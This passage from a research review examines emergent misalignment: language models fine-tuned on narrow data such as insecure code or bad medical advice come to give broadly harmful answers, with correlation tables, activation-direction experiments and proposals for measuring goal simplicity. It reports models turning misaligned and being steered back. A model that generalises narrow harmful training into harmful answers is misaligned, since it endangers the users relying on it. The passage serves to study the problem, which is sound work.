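Li and colleagues found that emergent misalignment depends heavily on the training data. They collected 822 requests that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning each model, they measured how far its internal activity on each request was from its average activity on the fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning, another language model rated how harmful the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, meaning that requests closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get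 more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

A model that had simply learned "be harmful" should not show this pattern, unless requests that resemble the training data also leave more room for harm. That may be part of the explanation, because for three of the four fine-tuning datasets, requests closer to the data tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more freedom in its answers. The fourth dataset, of insecure code, did not have this problem. The correlations also use averages over groups of up to 20 requests and the network layer that gave the best result, and both choices tend to make a correlation look stronger.

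As a further check, Li and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with ordinary models that they either told to be evil or showed eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the correlation between distance and harmfulness for each.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
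| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | about 0 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

They conclude that emergent misalignment is not the same as taking on a generally evil persona. The average correlation for instructed models, only −0.08, supports this conclusion, but it combines large correlations in opposite directions. For Olmo, the instructed model shows as strong a pattern as the fine-tuned one, so the contrast is less clear than the average suggests.

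Li and colleagues also looked inside the models for a direction in the network's activity that distinguishes misaligned answers from normal ones. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found very similar directions in models fine-tuned on different data, as one would expect if the models had all adopted the same disposition. Li and colleagues found the same for data in similar formats. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but the similarity for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

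They also tried removing these directions from a version of Olmo fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time before any removal. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. This result would be surprising if both models had learned a pointer to the same concept of harm.

Changing the format of the data while keeping the content, for instance by turning medical advice into computer code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also finds that the effect is sensitive to minor features of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. When the answers were similar in length, the researchers could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and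 then aligned again.

This evidence points more to a tendency that spreads from the training examples to whatever the pretrained model treats as similar than to a single compact goal of being harmful. Brown and Young's agents generalised similarly, since training on one object raised the value of others according to their similarity. This pattern could still reflect a kind of simplicity bias, because a function that changes gradually with distance is simple in the sense of being smooth. The fine-tuned models look more like this smooth function than like "always be harmful", which is simple only in that it has a short description.

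The role of pretraining is plausible but less well supported. Some indirect evidence comes from the Llama model fine-tuned on financial data. Steering it with a direction for honesty taken from the original model reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. Fine-tuning had apparently left the existing representation of honesty in place. A more direct test would apply the same fine-tuning to models that differ only in how much harmful text they saw in pretraining. Researchers could also restrict fine-tuning to very few numbers, such as the 13 in the earlier mathematics experiment, and see whether broad misalignment requires fewer than narrow misalignment.

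### Measuring the length of a goal

None of these experiments measured a goal's description length separately from how easily the network learned it. Brown and Young inferred the strength of each feature from the agents' choices, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted how many seeds led to each preference. Even the test with coloured digits estimated description length from the speed of learning. If researchers call a goal simple because networks learn it easily, they can't use its simplicity to explain that ease.

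Langosco and colleagues compared something like description lengths to tell an agent with the wrong goal from one that had merely stopped working. Using artificial routes through a grid, they calculated how probable each route was if the agent was heading for some square, and how probable it was if the agent was following a fixed set of reactions. The less probable a route is, the more bits it takes to describe. A route to the wrong square took about 20 bits to describe as the pursuit of a goal and about 43 as a set of reactions, which marks it as goal-directed. However, the calculation treats every square as an equally likely goal, so it can't show that one goal is simpler than another.

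The forum post proposes measuring how many weights a goal leaves free by slightly changing a trained network and training it again, or by disabling parts of it to see how easily its behaviour breaks. Its authors had not run these tests. The λ estimates described earlier for the simulated mouse are similar to the first test, but they apply to the whole policy, including how the mouse sees and moves.

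To isolate the goal, researchers could start with a network that can already find its way around a maze and recognise every colour and shape, but has no preference among objects. They could train one copy to go to red objects and another to go to crosses, using mazes that distinguish the two goals, and find the smallest change to the weights that reliably produces each behaviour. They would record the sizes of those changes before training new copies on red crosses alone, then see which goal the new copies adopt. If the copies usually adopted the goal that needed the smaller change, and if their choice switched in networks where the sizes were reversed, that would be good evidence that description length affects which goal a network learns. The researchers would also need to match how quickly the network learns each goal, perhaps by adjusting the brightness of the objects, because otherwise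 speed of learning could explain the result equally well.
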